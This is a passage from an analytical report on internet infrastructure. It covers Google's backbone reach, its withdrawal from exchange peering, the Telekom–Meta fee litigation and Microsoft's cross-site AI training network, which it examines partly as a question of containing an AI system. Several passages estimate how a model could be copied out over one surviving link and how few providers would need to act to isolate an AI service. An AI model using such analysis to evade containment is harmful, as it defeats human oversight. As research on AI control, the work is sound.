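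According to Koley and Singh, traffic on the backbone grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025, which is nearly 60 percent a year. Meares gives a sevenfold increase for the same period, but that figure is for bandwidth and dates from April 2025. Part of the growth comes from AI. Koley and Singh explain that data is much easier to move than electricity, so Google builds data centers where it can get power and uses the network to spread AI work across them.

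Google Cloud says its network connects to more than 5,700 internet providers and partner networks. These connections determine how well Google could manage without the big transit carriers.

### Reaching the internet without the big carriers

Arnold, He and colleagues (2020), in *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, tried to measure how many networks Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM could each reach without the Tier-1 carriers, which pay nobody for transit, or the large regional and global carriers just below them, which the paper calls Tier-2. The 76 percent figure in the worked example of how a data center is connected comes from this study.

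Public records of BGP routes show most links between carriers and their paying customers, but they miss most of the direct links between cloud companies and smaller networks. To find those, Arnold and colleagues rented virtual machines in 49 locations across the four clouds. From each machine, they traced the route to every block of IPv4 addresses and noted the first outside network on the route. This raised the number of networks known to connect directly to Google from 818 to 7,757.

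They then added these links to a map of the internet and simulated how a cloud company's routes would spread across it. Simulated networks followed the usual rule that a peer passes on routes only to its own customers. APNIC's *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (2020), by Arnold, briefly explains the procedure. The study first removed each company's own transit carriers, then all the Tier-1 carriers and finally the Tier-2 carriers, and counted the networks that still received a route.

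| Company | Neighbors found in 2020 | Networks out of reach without its own transit carriers (of 69,488) | Networks reachable without Tier-1 and Tier-2 carriers, 2015 | The same, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7,757 | 174 | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| Microsoft | 3,580 | 5,013 | 62.6% | 84.6% |
| IBM | 3,702 | 5,561 | 71.8% | 82.2% |
| Amazon | 1,389 | 6,657 | 57.7% | 75.0% |

Google had only three transit carriers in this data, and losing all of them would have put just 174 networks out of reach. Even without the two upper tiers, it could reach more of the internet than any other network except the carriers Level 3 and Hurricane Electric. According to the study's summary, all four cloud companies could reach over 76 percent of the internet, but the detailed results put Amazon slightly lower.

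The study also calculated which networks the companies would depend on most without the big carriers. Google would have depended most on Rostelecom, to reach roughly 717 other networks. Amazon would have depended most on Durand do Brasil, a Brazilian carrier, to reach about 5,900.

Google and Microsoft checked the results against their own records and confirmed that 85 to 89 percent of the neighbors the study found were real. The study missed 21 percent of Microsoft's neighbors, so it may have underestimated how well connected the companies were. The changes it reports since 2015 are less reliable. The older data included no traced routes from inside Microsoft, which probably explains part of Microsoft's apparent gain of 22 points.

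All of this describes the internet in September 2020. Dang, Mohan and colleagues (2021), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Short RTTs*, later found that private backbones and direct peering made delays more consistent over long distances. *Measuring Latency Reduction and the Digital Divide of Cloud Edge Datacenters* also measured delay, using data from 2022, but took its reachability figure from Arnold and colleagues.

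Google's own count of 5,700 connected networks is lower than the study's 7,757. The two may not count the same things, and the study wrongly identified some networks as neighbors. Google has also cut back on peering at internet exchanges since the study, so its reachability may have worsened in some ways.

### Routes and spare capacity

This model counts a network as reachable if a route to it exists, even if the links along that route are full. Suppose Google sends 80 units of traffic to an access network over a private interconnect, and the only other path goes through a small carrier with room for 20. If the interconnect closes, the model still counts the access network as reachable, although the carrier can't take 60 of the 80 units.

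The model also gives every network the same weight, so a village internet provider counts as much as a national telephone company. This can be misleading. According to figures Microsoft gave Arnold and colleagues, it had about ten times as many peers through route servers at internet exchanges as it had direct peers, but the route-server peers handled only 18 percent of its internet traffic. Losing a few of the largest direct peers could hurt Microsoft more than losing thousands of route-server peers.

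In a crisis, traffic from the failed paths also moves onto the working ones. Wetherall and colleagues work through a case in which half the paths between two places fail. Half the connections have to pick a new path, and half of those find a working one on the first attempt. The load on the working paths therefore rises by 50 percent almost immediately, and doubles once all the affected connections have moved. Google can slow its less urgent transfers to make room, but an outside carrier that receives Google's traffic may not be able to do the same.

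Capacity was scarce in March 2024, after a suspected undersea avalanche damaged four cables off West Africa. Google's Equiano cable stayed in service, and according to Meares, businesses affected by the outages bought fiber and capacity from Google to get back online.

The model can also err in the other direction, because it leaves out any peers that would sell Google transit if the big carriers disappeared.

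The gap between reachability and capacity may give a carrier more leverage in a commercial dispute than the 2020 results suggest. It matters much less for containing an AI system, because one surviving link can be enough to copy the system out. Koley and Singh calculate that a petabyte of data takes 22.2 hours to cross a link of 100 gigabits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte copy of an AI model could be sent out of the building in 80 seconds.

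### What Google still needs from others

Google still used transit carriers in 2020, and it can't reach users without their internet providers' access networks. Neither the carriers nor the internet providers control the backbone between Google's data centers.

The owners of leased fiber and the operators of the sites where undersea cables come ashore can interfere with the backbone, but they may not know which of their fibers lead to a particular data center. Undersea cables also need permission from the governments of the countries where they land. Arnold and colleagues cite an estimate that cloud companies together owned or leased about half of the world's undersea fiber capacity.

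The electricity company has more direct control over the building. Koley and Singh describe data centers whose location and size depend on the power available. A supplier that cut off the power would stop the computers once any backup ran out, without needing to know anything about fibers or routes. But it would stop only the machines it supplied, and Google designed its network so that data centers with different power supplies can share the same work.

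## Google's retreat from internet exchanges

In 2015, Google would peer with any network, anywhere, with as much capacity as possible. Since early 2025, it has refused new peers at internet exchanges, and it tells networks too small for a private interconnect to reach it through a larger network. Exchange operators therefore have less connectivity to withdraw from Google than they had in 2020, when Arnold and colleagues measured how well it could manage without the big carriers. Small networks have also lost some power, and the large carriers and access networks that still connect to Google directly have probably gained some.

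### The steps from 2015 to 2025

YouTube was growing quickly in 2015, and Google wanted to reach its users without paying carriers for transit. By 2025 Google had direct connections to many networks, and its cloud business was driving the expansion of its edge. Companies that use the cloud are sensitive to even small changes in delay, Schwartz (2025) explained in *Inside Google Peering*, a talk at an industry meeting in Vietnam that September. Schwartz, a product manager for peering at Google, also listed five changes to Google's peering policy between 2022 and 2025. Notices that Google sent at the time help to date them.

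By April 2024, Google had announced that its peers would need redundant private interconnects, so that a single failure or maintenance job would be less likely to disrupt their traffic. On April 3 it notified exchanges that it would stop exchanging routes with their route servers. According to Google's *Drain of routes for Route-Servers in your IX* (2024), it would keep its ports and its existing sessions with individual members, and other members could request sessions. Schwartz says Google wanted more control over incoming traffic and less risk of hijacks, in which a network announces addresses that belong to someone else. Later that month Google launched its Verified Peering Provider program, which certifies carriers that are well connected to Google.

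Google also decided to leave exchanges that it reached only over long-distance links from another city, including one in Minneapolis that it reached from Chicago. *Peering with Google no longer available at MICE IX* (Anderberg, 2024) reproduces the notice in which Google told members of the Minneapolis exchange that it would withdraw its routes on September 16, 2024.

Google's last step was to refuse new peers at exchanges. Bhatia (2025), in *Change in Google's peering policy*, dates this to between February 14 and March 6, 2025, which fits Schwartz's "Q1 2025". A new private interconnect now needs a 100-gigabit port and at least 10 gigabits per second of traffic. Bhatia, a network engineer, takes the traffic minimum to mean the peak flow from Google to the other network. Google also wants at least two such connections, according to *Notes from 6/17 Peering & Routing SIG call* (Schmiedt,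 2025), which went to members of the US university network Internet2.

Schwartz promised that Google would maintain its existing exchange sessions, but some exchange operators expect otherwise. Extreme IX's *Google's Peering Policy Is Changing* warns Indian networks that Google will soon end all its sessions with individual members over exchanges and is also expected to phase out smaller private interconnects. Google hadn't finished withdrawing by June 2026, when Extreme IX's *Planned Maintenance* (2026) listed three Google addresses still in use at the Delhi exchange.

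The move to larger private interconnects has also caused trouble. In May 2026, Clayton Zekelman complained on a network operators' mailing list that Google had asked him to replace a 10-gigabit connection with a 100-gigabit one, and had then shut down the old connection before the new one worked. Lee (2026), an interconnection manager at Google, replied that he had escalated the matter.

### Congested ports and failed backups

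Google's main complaint about exchanges is that many networks share one port. If a customer suddenly uploads a lot of data to Google's cloud storage, the burst can fill Google's port on the exchange, and every other member sending traffic through that port may lose packets. Route servers made this worse by announcing Google's addresses to many networks at once, which attracted more incoming traffic. On a private interconnect, a burst competes only with traffic from the same network, and Schwartz finds that large providers are better at steering traffic around congestion. Google had connections in more than 64 metropolitan areas, most with several exchanges, so dealing with each congested port took a lot of work.

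The other complaint is that when a connection fails, Google may move the traffic to another city or even another continent. Schwartz cites a customer in Latin America whose delay rose from about 80 milliseconds to about 350.

For some companies the backup doesn't work. Each of their firewalls records the connections that leave through it and accepts only packets that belong to those connections. If a reply comes back through another city, the firewall there has no record of the connection and discards it, even though a routing table would still show a working path. The 2020 reachability figures therefore understate how vulnerable some cloud customers are to a disconnection.

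Bhatia accepts that Google's technical reasons make sense on their own, but he doubts they justify the whole policy. Schwartz's example of a congested port came from NSW-IX, an exchange in Sydney. When Bhatia checked in 2025, Google had only 20 gigabits of capacity there, while at least 24 other participants had more than 100. Google could have bought a bigger port, and refusing new peers does nothing about bursts from existing ones.

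He suspects that Google mostly wants to save money and engineers' time for its cloud and AI businesses. He guesses that very little of Google's traffic goes by transit, so turning away small peers would barely change what it pays carriers. His explanation is compatible with Schwartz's account, since congestion at hundreds of small connections also takes up engineers' time.

### Reaching Google through a larger network

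A small internet provider that can't get a private interconnect can buy ordinary transit from a carrier that Google has approved as a Verified Peering Provider, or VPP. Its subscribers' packets cross the VPP's network and enter Google's over the VPP's private interconnects. The small provider pays the VPP, and Google charges neither of them for the program. Google also recommends VPPs to companies that use its cloud.

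*Introducing the Verified Peering Provider program, a simple alternative to Direct Peering* (Schwartz, 2024) lists Verizon, Lumen, AT&T, Arelion, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom and KDDI among the first members. Silver members need private interconnects at two of Google's edge sites in one metropolitan area, while gold members need at least four private interconnects across two areas. Members can't have BGP sessions with Google over an exchange, so a carrier that joins has to give up any it still has. Google makes no promise about the quality of the service, though the carrier may offer one, according to Google Cloud's *Verified Peering Provider overview*.

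Exchanges can join too, but each must put its own autonomous system between Google and its members. Google then has a single BGP session with the exchange's network, over redundant private interconnects, instead of one with each member. Schwartz described this "Layer 3 IX" in a later version of his talk, given in Brazil, and presented it as a new source of revenue for exchanges. The arrangement departs from IX-F's definition of an exchange, because members' traffic with Google passes through a third network.

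DE-CIX, which runs the large Frankfurt exchange, became a gold VPP in August 2025 and announced that the service was already live at its exchanges in Germany, the United States, India and several other countries (DE-CIX, 2025). Its Mexican subsidiary started the service at the end of March 2026, and demand seems to have been strong, since by mid-April DE-CIX was doubling its capacity to Google in Querétaro (DE-CIX, 2026). The data center company Equinix says its internet access service is also a gold VPP (Equinix, *Google Verified Peering Partner*, 2026).

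The Sydney exchange found a similar way to bring Google back. In November 2025 its operator, IAA, began connecting members to Google through its own network, initially with 200 gigabits of capacity, ten times what Bhatia had found on Google's own port. IAA needed explicit permission from Google to pass on its routes, according to IAA's *Optimising your connectivity as a Google Verified Peering Provider (VPP)* (2025). Members that use the route servers get the service by default and can leave it in about five minutes.

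Members can't easily tell how much of that capacity will be free when they need it. Bhatia points out that a network operator with its own 100-gigabit fiber link to Google knows the capacity exists, while one that goes through a carrier has to trust that the carrier hasn't sold the same capacity several times over. In his view, Google is handing its congestion problem to someone else.

### Who gains leverage

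Small networks had little leverage over Google before the change, and they have less now. In India, Jio and Airtel serve most users. Bhatia guesses that, apart from those two and a few other networks with private interconnects, all the networks there together carry a low single-digit percentage of Google's Indian traffic. Google could lose a small provider without much harm, but few providers could keep their subscribers if YouTube stopped working.

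Large carriers gain leverage over the small providers that buy from them, and may gain some over Google as well. If 50 small providers that used to peer with Google at an exchange now all reach it through one carrier, a dispute between that carrier and Google could interrupt service for all 50 until they found another route. Where several VPPs compete, the providers could switch fairly quickly. In a country with one dominant carrier, they may have no alternative, and Bhatia expects Google to exchange more traffic with that carrier in such markets. If the carrier is also the largest access network, it already controls the only route to its own subscribers.

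An exchange that becomes a VPP still matters somewhat to its members, but it now needs Google's permission and must meet Google's conditions. Google also decides how much equipment to put in other networks. An engineer at Midco, a provider in the upper Midwest, wrote in the Minneapolis discussion that Google's last two additions to its caches there had come 9 to 12 months later than he wanted.

Governments may find it easier to cut their populations off from outside services. Kreitem (2026) argues in *The Peering Disconnect*, a report for the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, that this is easier when a few large carriers handle everyone's traffic than when many networks connect to each other locally. A government that wanted to isolate an AI data center from users in its own country would then have fewer companies to give orders to.

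### Decline or transformation

Aguiar and Kreitem (2026) warned in *The Shift in Peering Threatening the Internet’s Foundations*, a June post on the Internet Society's blog, that the move away from local exchanges was making the internet less resilient. Content companies used to put servers at local exchanges, where every provider could reach them. They can now serve a whole region from one hub and make agreements with the largest providers. Smaller providers have to go through the larger ones, so a failure at a large provider affects more people, and traffic that could have stayed in the country depends on international cables.

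Aguiar and Kreitem somewhat overstate how restrictive the VPP program is. They describe a VPP as the path all other local networks must use, but a network can choose between VPPs, buy ordinary transit or, if it has enough traffic, get its own private interconnect. Existing exchange sessions also continue for now.

Kreitem's report illustrates the danger of depending on one large network with the 2022 failure of the Canadian provider Rogers, which cut nearly a quarter of the country's connectivity. That failure happened before Google stopped accepting new exchange peers. Kreitem also asks what would happen in a hypothetical country where a single VPP-style agreement covered 70 percent of users. Neither publication measures whether Google's policy has made outages more common or more severe.

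Luciani and Souter (2026) are more optimistic in *Peering market at a glance*. They examined exchanges on several continents and concluded that the market is "not in decline, it is in transformation". Worldwide, the capacity of exchanges is still growing, though more slowly, while the number of connected networks has recently dipped. Luciani and Souter both work for Namex, an exchange in Rome, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they also acknowledge that far more traffic crosses private interconnects than the public switches at Namex and LINX, according to the exchanges' members.

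Some of the apparent decline comes from poor records. Luciani and Souter used PeeringDB, a database in which networks list their own connections. It showed a downturn in Britain, but LINX reported that average daily traffic on its LON1 exchange in London rose 54 percent between 2021 and 2025. Netnod, which runs exchanges in Sweden, said its members sometimes forget to register. IX.br, a very large Brazilian exchange, had removed inactive members, so its member count fell even though the remaining members used more bandwidth.

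Direct measurements of traffic also show growth. In *Five Blind Men and the Internet*, Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever collected public statistics from 472 exchanges throughout 2023 and 2024 and found that average daily traffic rose from 138 to 200 terabits per second. These exchanges had 87 percent of the port capacity listed worldwide, so a few unusual exchanges are unlikely to explain the result. The study ended just before Google stopped accepting new peers, so it can't show the effect of that decision.

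Philip Smith, an interconnection specialist whom Luciani and Souter invited to comment, is less reassured than they are. He expects hyperscalers to keep withdrawing from shared exchanges, with Google among the first. He thinks the largest exchanges face an identity crisis because direct access to those companies was part of what the exchanges sold. Luciani and Souter largely agree that hyperscalers are no longer the main audience for local exchanges, but they see a future for these exchanges in serving smaller networks and keeping local traffic local.

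The two sides are therefore mostly measuring different things. Exchanges can carry more traffic every year while a small provider loses its direct route to Google, and both seem to be happening. The growth in traffic is good evidence against a general collapse, but it doesn't show who can still connect directly, which is the Internet Society's concern.

### Port capacity is not traffic

Hyperscalers still have a lot of equipment at exchanges. In July 2026, Hernández, in *Public Peering Remains Important in the Hyperscale Era*, added up the port capacity that ten large networks list in PeeringDB. His figures for the four hyperscalers are:

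| Company | Exchanges | Ports | Port capacity (terabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 202 | 429 | 69.4 |
| Amazon | 263 | 335 | 51.2 |
| Microsoft | 210 | 374 | 39.0 |
| Google | 179 | 322 | 29.9 |

Google has the least capacity of the four and uses the fewest exchanges, which fits its preference for private interconnects. But the data is a single snapshot, so it can't show how much Google has withdrawn. The entries may also be out of date, although Hernández is fairly confident in them because most of these companies update theirs automatically.

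Port capacity is the most traffic a port can carry, and a network may use only a small part of it because operators leave room for growth and failures. At NAPAfrica, South Africa's largest exchange, members' ports total nearly 40 terabits per second, but Luciani and Souter put peak traffic at a little over 5.6, about a seventh of that. A port still counts toward the total if its owner has moved most of the traffic to private interconnects and kept the port as a backup.

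Exchanges publish their total traffic, but these totals don't show how much belongs to Google or Meta. Hernández gives an average of 18 terabits per second for São Paulo, with a peak of 31. Equinix Singapore averages 14 and peaks at 20, and Frankfurt averages 12 and peaks at 18. The Frankfurt average agrees with DE-CIX's figure of close to 45 exabytes for 2024, or about 11.4 terabits per second. The São Paulo figures are less clear, since Luciani and Souter report peaks of more than 40 there. Kirci and colleagues exclude private interconnects from their data.

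France has more useful figures because its telecom regulator, Arcep, collects data from internet providers. Arcep's *Barometer of Data interconnection in France 2025* (2025) estimates that traffic into the main French providers was 50.8 terabits per second at the end of 2024. About 47 percent of the traffic into the four largest came from Netflix, Akamai, Facebook, Google and Amazon. Only 1.4 percent of the traffic exchanged with those four providers passed through exchanges in France, according to Arcep figures cited by France-IX (2026), which runs exchanges there. If that share held for all incoming traffic, the exchanges would have carried about 0.7 terabits per second.

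This can't be applied to every country, and it leaves out smaller French providers, which probably depend more on exchanges. Bortzmeyer (2026) also questions whether bytes are the right way to compare public peering with transit. An hour of video uses far more data than an hour of banking, but a user may miss the video less.

### If an exchange closed its ports to Google

If a large European exchange shut all of Google's ports without warning, most subscribers of the big access networks would notice nothing, because their providers have private interconnects with Google and often cache its popular videos.

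Members that still peer with Google over the exchange would lose those sessions. Their traffic would move to other connections with Google or to their transit carriers, as Extreme IX told its members to expect during the maintenance in Delhi. If the other paths had enough capacity, users would see slightly longer delays at most. Customers of a small provider with little spare transit might see videos stall in the evening. Some companies could lose their connection to Google's cloud if their firewalls rejected the rerouted packets.

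Members that reached Google through the exchange's VPP service would be unaffected at first, since that service uses private interconnects rather than Google's ports on the switch. The exchange would have to end the service separately.

Minneapolis was a milder version of this test, because Google left by choice and gave members at least 25 days' notice. An engineer at US Internet, a provider with several Google caches and private interconnects, expected minimal impact on his users. But David Farmer of the University of Minnesota described a regional network that got the vast majority of its Google traffic through the exchange, with a normal daytime peak of 20 to 25 gigabits per second. That peak was more than twice the minimum Google later set for a private interconnect, but Google had already removed its equipment from Minneapolis. Members could pay for their own link to Chicago, use transit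 or try to get a cache. The exchanges in Kansas City and St. Louis had chosen caches years earlier, when Google left those cities.

Other hyperscalers may depend on exchanges more than Google does. Meta lists 6.4 terabits per second of capacity at the São Paulo exchange alone, and Hernández infers that public peering is Meta's main way of delivering traffic in Brazil. If the exchange shut Meta's ports, many more people would probably notice than if it shut Google's.

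None of these cases would affect the links between Google's data centers, which belong to its backbone. Bhatia notes that AI needs enormous bandwidth inside data centers and very little where they connect to the internet. Disconnecting exchanges in an emergency would therefore leave an AI system's sites connected to each other, and most users could still reach the system.

Some exchange operators could do more than close ports. LINX and Namex also arrange private interconnects for their members, and in 2022 LINX ended all its services to two Russian networks, not just access to its exchange switch. Equinix owns data centers where networks install their routers, and it runs five of the 20 exchanges where the networks in Hernández's study have the most capacity. Such a company could unplug private interconnects as well as exchange ports. It could interrupt the backbone only if some of the hyperscaler's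 long-distance fiber also ran through its building.

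## Deutsche Telekom against Meta: the network that holds the users

Deutsche Telekom is Germany's former telephone monopoly and runs the country's largest access network. For years Meta paid Telekom for the private interconnects that brought Facebook and Instagram to its subscribers. In 2020 Meta's subsidiary Edge Network Services canceled the contract but kept using the cables. Telekom sued, and two German courts have since examined how much power an access network has over a hyperscaler.

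### A canceled contract and cables still in use

Telekom set up more than 20 private interconnects for Meta's exclusive use, according to Landgericht Köln (2024), the regional court in Cologne that first heard the case. Almost everything Meta sent to Telekom's subscribers crossed them. *What is a fair share of cost between network operators*, an account of the later appeal by the law firm Steptoe, lists 24 interconnects at seven locations and adds that the fee depended on bandwidth.

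Meta was paying Telekom about €5.8 million a year. It reportedly asked for a 40 percent discount and Telekom offered 16 percent, a difference of about €1.4 million a year, according to Mobile Europe's *Deutsche Telekom wins Meta IP transit case*. Meta made almost $40 billion in profit in 2021, so it probably cared more about the precedent than the price. In *Cologne Regional Court Rules*, Kopf, Telekom's head of public and regulatory affairs, says Meta argued in court that Telekom was the only network still charging it.

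When the talks stalled, Edge canceled. Telekom accepted the cancellation but wrote that it would keep carrying the traffic only if Edge paid on the old terms until the companies agreed on new ones. Edge answered that it would use the same interconnects under "settlement-free" peering, in which neither network pays the other. It kept sending data and did not pay the monthly invoices. Telekom filed its lawsuit in July 2021.

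On May 14, 2024, the Cologne court ordered Edge to pay more than €20 million. It treated Telekom's letter as an offer and Edge's continued use of the interconnects as acceptance. The judges reasoned that Edge could have disconnected them or sent its traffic through public peering, but had not "pulled the cable". They said it didn't matter whether an engineer would call the service peering or transit, because both companies had meant the same thing.

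Telekom hadn't disconnected Meta either. It left the ports open for more than three years while Meta wasn't paying, whereas Hurricane Electric disconnected McColo within an hour. Most of Telekom's subscribers would have noticed trouble with WhatsApp, but few of Hurricane Electric's other customers would have missed McColo.

### Another way into the same network

In September 2024, Meta announced in *Why We’re Having to End Our Direct Peering Relationship With Deutsche Telekom* (2024) that its traffic to Telekom now went through an unnamed third-party transit provider. heise online's *Dispute over costs* warned that the data might take a longer path to Telekom's subscribers. Wood (2024) reported in *Fair share debate boils over between Deutsche Telekom and Meta* that each company accused the other of abusing its power. Streaming Media Blog's *What Many Are Getting Wrong* (2024) pointed out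 that Meta had no legal duty to buy access from Telekom, nor did Telekom have to peer for free.

Edge appealed the Cologne judgment, and Telekom asked for another €10 million to cover the time up to August 11, 2024. On February 10, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled for Telekom, bringing the total to more than €30 million. The claim starts in March 2021, according to *Meta unit loses appeal against Deutsche Telekom over network services* (Murray, 2026), so the total averages nearly €9 million a year. That is about 50% more than the old price, perhaps because Meta's traffic had grown. The court did not allow a further appeal. Edge had one month from receiving the judgment to challenge that refusal at the Federal Court of Justice, and it is unclear whether it did.

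Edge had also argued that Telekom was abusing a dominant position, which would have made the contract void. Meta (2024) told BEREC that Telekom was "artificially constraining the ability to reach German consumers". Both courts disagreed. The Cologne judges found that the two companies depended on each other. The Düsseldorf judges added that Meta's switch to a transit provider proved it could do without the direct links, and that Telekom's own customers pressured it to deliver Meta's services at good quality.

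The Düsseldorf reasoning makes sense for a dispute about price, but transit is a much weaker alternative if Telekom tries to shut Meta out. The new transit provider still has to hand the traffic to Telekom, which can charge for that connection too, refuse to enlarge it or close it. Unlike a transit carrier, which cannot choose the competitor that replaces it, an access network therefore has some control over how much traffic its opponent can restore.

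Telekom's critics say it uses this control against companies that don't pay. At Telekom's 2026 shareholder meeting, Lohninger (2026), of the digital rights group epicenter.works, said a service runs smoothly on Telekom's network only if it pays Telekom, directly or through a provider that does. He described thousands of complaints from subscribers about services that stalled, and said the trouble disappeared when they used another network or paid for a VPN. A VPN sends a user's traffic through an intermediary's servers, so it enters Telekom's network over the intermediary's connection. Lohninger is a campaigner, and his evidence is complaints in online forums, not measurements. But a VPN uses the same home line, so if it does fix the problem, the bottleneck is probably where Telekom's network connects to others.

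His group and three partners complained to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecom regulator, in April 2025. The complaint by epicenter.works lists AI applications among the affected services. The regulator was still examining the complaint at the end of April 2026, according to its *Net Neutrality in Germany* (2026). The complaint concerns subscribers' rights, so a decision wouldn't settle what Meta owes.

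Cloudflare, which protects and delivers other companies' websites, ended its own long dispute with Telekom in September 2026. According to Hesse (2026), in *Peering*, Telekom's business arm will sell Cloudflare's security services, and the two networks will connect directly, apparently without conventional network fees. An access network can evidently get something other than a fee for connecting.

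Most companies are in a weaker position than Meta or Cloudflare. If a small German firm's website slows down, few subscribers will blame Telekom. Lohninger says affected companies are afraid to speak publicly in case Telekom raises their prices or cuts them off from 40 percent of the German market.

### Who should pay for the connection

Telekom argues that a handful of companies send it far more data than they receive from it, and that it has to keep expanding its network to deliver that data. Kopf writes that networks traditionally waived charges only when they exchanged similar volumes. By his account, 71 percent of the world's data traffic now runs over backbones and delivery networks that belong to a few large companies. European law requires carriers, but not those private networks, to treat all traffic equally. He argues that if carriers can't charge the companies, subscribers will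 pay more or carriers will invest less. He wants a regulator or another arbitrator to set the price when the two sides can't agree.

Meta replies that Telekom's subscribers ask for the data and already pay Telekom to deliver it. It peers with thousands of other networks for free, and says its infrastructure spending lowers carriers' costs by bringing content closer to users. In a paper based on a report that Edge commissioned, Coppik adds that carrying traffic to one's own customers isn't transit. Lohninger cites a 2021 survey in which 99.9996 percent of peering agreements involved no payment. But that figure counts agreements, not traffic, so a link that carries much of Germany's Instagram traffic counts the same as one between two small local providers.

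European regulators have mostly rejected the case for a new charge. In slides from 2025, BEREC reported few disputes since 2017 and no structural problem in the peering and transit markets. nog.fi's *Fair Share and BEREC Update*, a presentation for Finnish network operators, says that telecom operators and content companies depend on each other. It also says that upgrades for extra traffic cost very little compared with the total cost of a network, and finds no evidence that content companies are free-riding.

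This is compatible with BEREC's view that bargaining power has shifted toward the access networks, if those networks seldom gain by using that power against companies their subscribers care about. Telekom's patience with Meta's unpaid invoices fits this explanation, as does Lohninger's claim that large American companies pay less than European ones for the same service.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026 that would leave payment to negotiation. A carrier or a company in a closely related business could ask for conciliation. BEREC would then give an opinion, and the national regulator would meet with the parties and record either their agreement or its own proposal (Nieminen, 2026). The Act would also extend the legal concept of interconnection to private networks, including those that deliver content.

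Lawyers and analysts disagree about what that extension would do. Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026) finds neither network fees nor binding dispute resolution in the proposal. Steptoe thinks one article of the proposal could eventually let national regulators set fees. BEREC wanted the conciliation plan clarified, according to MLex's *EU telecom regulators want clarity on draft rules on network fee 'conciliation'* (2026).

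The text may still change a lot. A draft leaked from a European Parliament committee in June would make conciliation mandatory, according to epicenter.works' *Digital Networks Act Analysis of the IMCO Draft Opinion* (2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants the Act to give carriers more room to treat traffic differently. On December 1, while the talks in Brussels continued, Lensing objected in the open letter *Hören Sie auf, an der Netzneutralität zu rütteln, Herr Wildberger!* (2026) that this would favor whoever can pay most, which today means the American hyperscalers.

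### How many access networks would have to act

Under the EU's net neutrality rules, Telekom can't block or slow down a particular service to win a commercial dispute. The rules make an exception for orders from courts and legally empowered authorities, so a government may be able to use an access network's position in ways its owner can't. To fight certain serious threats, Germany's information security office can already order providers with more than 100,000 customers to divert data. The Bundesnetzagentur counted 11 such orders in the year to April 2026.

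Suppose the German government wanted to cut an AI service off from everyone in the country. We can use Lohninger's 40 percent as Telekom's share of home and office lines, though it is a campaigner's figure. For its three largest competitors, we can assume roughly 25 percent for Vodafone, 10 percent for 1&1 and 6 percent for O2.

| Companies that block the service | Share of fixed lines |
|---|---|
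| Telekom | 40% |
| Telekom and Vodafone | 65% |
| Telekom, Vodafone and 1&1 | 75% |
| Telekom, Vodafone, 1&1 and O2 | 81% |

The same four companies run the country's four mobile networks, which LKZ's *Rückschlag für Mobilfunker 1&1* (2026) lists. One order to each company would therefore cover about four-fifths of fixed lines and nearly all phones.

The rest is harder, because many regional providers share the remaining 19 percent. If none of them had more than 2 percent, the government would need at least seven more to reach 95 percent of fixed lines. If they averaged half a percent, it would need 28 more. So between 11 and 32 companies in total would have to act together, and covering every subscriber would take many more. The security office's power to divert data doesn't apply to the smallest providers, because they have fewer than 100,000 customers.

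Four large German providers already coordinate to block websites that infringe copyright, so they have practical experience of joint action. Since July 2025, however, each new request has needed a court ruling, and an emergency order would have to take effect faster than that.

Some Telekom subscribers would also get around the block by using a VPN. Their packets would be addressed to the VPN company, so a filter on the service's own addresses would let them pass. Changing providers would help only if the new one wasn't blocking too, and many households have little choice. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) found effective competition in just four cities, where most consumers can choose among three access networks.

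Slowing the service down instead of blocking it would achieve even less, because a chatbot needs so little bandwidth.

Even if every access network in Germany blocked the service completely, only their subscribers would lose access to it. People in France could still use it, and the data center would stay connected to its sister sites and the rest of the internet, including companies' servers in Germany that don't depend on an access network.

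## Microsoft, Amazon and the carriers that lease them fiber

Some carriers have a degree of control over the links between an AI service's data centers, because hyperscalers lease part of their long-distance fiber from them. Germany's access networks have no control over those links, though they could block most people in the country from reaching the service. Microsoft wants to train single AI models across sites in different states, so it needs the links more than a company whose data centers operate independently. The carriers still own the cables, but a fiber lease leaves them with much less control than a telephone company once had over a customer's line.

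### One training job in two states

Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers to train and run AI models. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. A dedicated wide area network, the AI WAN, links it to older AI supercomputers and to a second Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the distance between the two sites at roughly 700 miles. They are far apart because Microsoft has to build where it can get land and power. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, says that training the largest models now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

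Each graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most used for AI, works on a slice of the training data. It then shares its results with all the others, and they update the model together, so the links have to be fast.

Distance causes little delay, since light crosses 700 miles of fiber in less than 6 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each site must send the other two bytes per parameter at every step, each site sends 2 terabytes per step. That would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection, but less than a second over a single pair of fiber strands with modern equipment, which can carry 20 terabits per second or more. A training job that would be very slow over an ordinary internet connection might therefore continue on one surviving pair of strands, if Microsoft held back its other traffic.

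If every strand between the two sites failed, the effect on a training job would depend on how Microsoft divides the work, and the published accounts differ. *PowerScale* describes the superfactory as splitting the model between sites, so that neither can finish a step alone. Russinovich's description sounds more like splitting the data. Large training jobs usually do both, dividing the model among nearby GPUs and keeping whole copies farther apart. If Microsoft does the same, the job would stop at the next exchange of results, but engineers could restart it at either site from the last saved version, with fewer GPUs.

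Data Center Frontier gives a third account, without citing a source, in which the main training run typically stays at one site while another handles later stages such as reinforcement learning. If so, a cut would do even less immediate damage. But the article was partly written with an AI tool, and its account fits poorly with Russinovich's statement that Microsoft needs to train across several regions.

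The network has grown more slowly than the early announcements suggested. Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that the AI WAN connected Atlanta and Wisconsin. But the Wisconsin data center didn't come online until that spring, six weeks ahead of schedule, according to Microsoft's next earnings call. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer'* (2026) reported in June that the first building there was finished. The fiber was probably ready before most of the computers in Wisconsin.

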